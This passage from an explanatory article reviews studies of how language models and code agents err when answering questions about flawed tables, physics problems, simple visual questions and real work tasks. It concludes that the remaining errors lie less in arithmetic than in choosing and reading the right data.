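|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.8 | 59.7 |
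| GPT-5 Mini | 27.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen Plus | 11.8 | 54.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4.5 | 41.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.4 | 32.6 |

Code helped four of the five models, three of them by about 30 points or more. MiniMax-M2.5 did worse with code, possibly in part because it had trouble operating the tool. In a related test that only required listing the flawed rows, 207 of its 900 submissions as a code agent were invalid, compared with 8 in direct mode.

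### Marking the wrong cells

To find out where the code agents failed, Zhang and colleagues had people review 154 of the flawed tables. Four students, working in pairs, identified every cell that was both wrong and relevant to the question, and decided whether to correct the value or drop the row. One of the researchers checked their work. Three models then answered each question from three versions of the table:

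- The **original** table still had its flaws.
- The **marked** table had a label around every relevant wrong value. The instructions stated that people had verified these errors, and that the model should correct each value if the table allowed it and otherwise exclude the row.
- The **repaired** table already had the corrections in it, and the unusable rows were gone.

| Model and mode | Original | Marked | Repaired |
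|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, direct | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen Plus, code agent | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, direct | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, code agent | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, direct | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, code agent | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |

With a repaired table and code, the models were almost always right. With the repaired table but no code, they got between a third and 70% of the same questions wrong, so calculating over a whole table was an obstacle that code removed. MiniMax's 92.9% also shows that it could use the tool well enough when the table was repaired.

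Marking the errors raised the code agents' accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and repairing the tables added another 39 to 59. The gain from marking is plausible, but for each model the statistical uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero. When a wrong value is only marked, the model still has to work out whether another column determines the correct value, then write a program that handles each marked row accordingly. Tables with relevant errors had about eight such rows on average, and a mistake in one of them can change the answer.

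The scores on repaired tables are so close to 100% partly because the reviewers had checked that their repairs led to the official answers. In a real spreadsheet, two careful analysts might disagree about which rows to drop.

### Finding the flawed rows

The models also had trouble finding the flaws. Zhang and colleagues moved the flawed rows around in 60 of the reviewed questions and changed nothing else. Row order didn't affect the correct answers. But in direct mode, GPT-5 Mini found all the flawed rows 61% of the time when they were near the end of the table and 44% when they were near the beginning. All three models in this test also did worse in direct mode when the flawed rows were spread out instead of close together. These effects were smaller for code agents and could be due to chance.

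The researchers used this to build a better procedure. The model inspects the table five times, with the rows in a different random order each time, and the software merges the five lists of suspicious rows. A code agent then checks each suspicion and repairs the table before it answers. With Qwen Plus, the merged lists were complete for 79% of the tables that had relevant flaws. Five inspections in the original order gave 59%, so repeated inspection helps more when the row order changes.

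The procedure, together with detailed written advice on repairs, raised the five code agents' accuracy by 4 to 19 points, to between 50% and 68%. With the procedure, Qwen Plus answered 49 of 53 questions correctly when the table was clean, 38 when the formats were inconsistent, 28 when there were contradictions, and 25 when there were bad values. Even when the model listed every flawed row, about a third of its answers were wrong (39 of 111).

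None of these five models was among the strongest of 2026. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with its reasoning switched off, and GPT-5 Mini used low reasoning effort in the improved procedure. Stronger models with more time to reason would very probably do better, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

### What the strongest models get right

On well-defined calculations, the leading models now make almost no mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

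Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution relied on a loose reading of the question's terms.

These problems required more than arithmetic. The researchers supplied numerical values for the quantities in a problem to make the answers checkable, but they included some irrelevant ones, so a model had to work out which to use, and Astra evidently could.

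The other models' published mistakes are also mostly wrong choices. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems, took the starting data for one problem from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It made this mistake only when it had web access. On another problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used a paper's formulas for five dimensions when the question was about four. These mistakes resemble reading the wrong column of a table, because the model calculates with an input that belongs to something else.

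Each model attempted the problems only once with web access and once without, so the difference between 49 and 46 could be luck. Astra itself solved 46 without the web. Each problem also had a single correct answer, unlike a request to summarise a spreadsheet. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen the theory and the question. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, the models are weaker at those earlier stages and tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting.

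### Right once and right every time

A model that can do a task may still fail at it occasionally, as Qwen3-8B did when reading tables. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 18 models from leading providers, using 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

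The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they were right at least once for every group. But when a model had to be right across all repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

These figures overstate how often the models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Only 12 of the 544 questions are ordinary arithmetic, possibly because models now get few such questions wrong. The test also does not allow external tools, so a code agent might do better on the counting and sorting.

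Code would help less with errors in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning also improved visual perception much less than it improved answers to questions in text. When a chart has no printed values, a program can calculate only with the numbers that the model has read off the picture. If the data is supplied as a text table, the model doesn't have to estimate values from a picture.

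### Real work at a research organisation

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It grades the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

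In the November follow-up by Hong (2026), titled *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models tested, including the two newer ones in the title, met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. Few of these tasks resemble writing up a table, so the results don't give an error rate for reports. But writing any report involves choosing the findings that matter, which no calculation tool does.

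### Nearly solved, or a different problem?

Mid-range models with code got 93% to 98% of questions right once the table was clean. GPT-5.5 was already getting single items from company filings right more than 99% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra does physics calculations that few people could attempt. These results could mean that false statements about data are nearly a solved problem, and that the remaining errors come from weak models, missing tools and bad data and will disappear as people use better models, tools and data.

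The other reading is that models now go wrong in choosing, reading and reporting the data rather than in arithmetic. The evidence on whole texts favours this reading. In Luo and colleagues' test of investment memos, the two systems that could run programs contradicted the companies' documents in about as many memos as the other two, mostly by giving wrong values. However, the systems that could run programs may not have done so for every figure.

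Models were already choosing wrong rows and wrong comparisons in 2020, and better models make fewer of these errors too, so it is slightly misleading to say that the errors have moved. MAC-SQL's wrong formulas and output columns became a larger share of its errors only because other kinds fell faster. The same has probably happened in reports. Code removes most of the calculation errors, and the remaining errors are harder to notice because the number is a correct answer to a slightly different question.

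A reader who checks a code agent's report by recalculating the 13.8% in the sales example would only confirm it. The reader has to look at the program and see that it divided by 580, or compare the sentence with the question and ask which shops, years and total the sentence refers to.

It is still unclear which of the two readings is right for the strongest models, but a test that would settle it already exists. If GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost as well on the original flawed tables as on the repaired ones, the first reading would be right for questions of this kind. The smaller code agents scored 50 to 68 points lower on the flawed tables. A gap near that size for the strongest models would show that exact arithmetic had left most of the difficulty in place.
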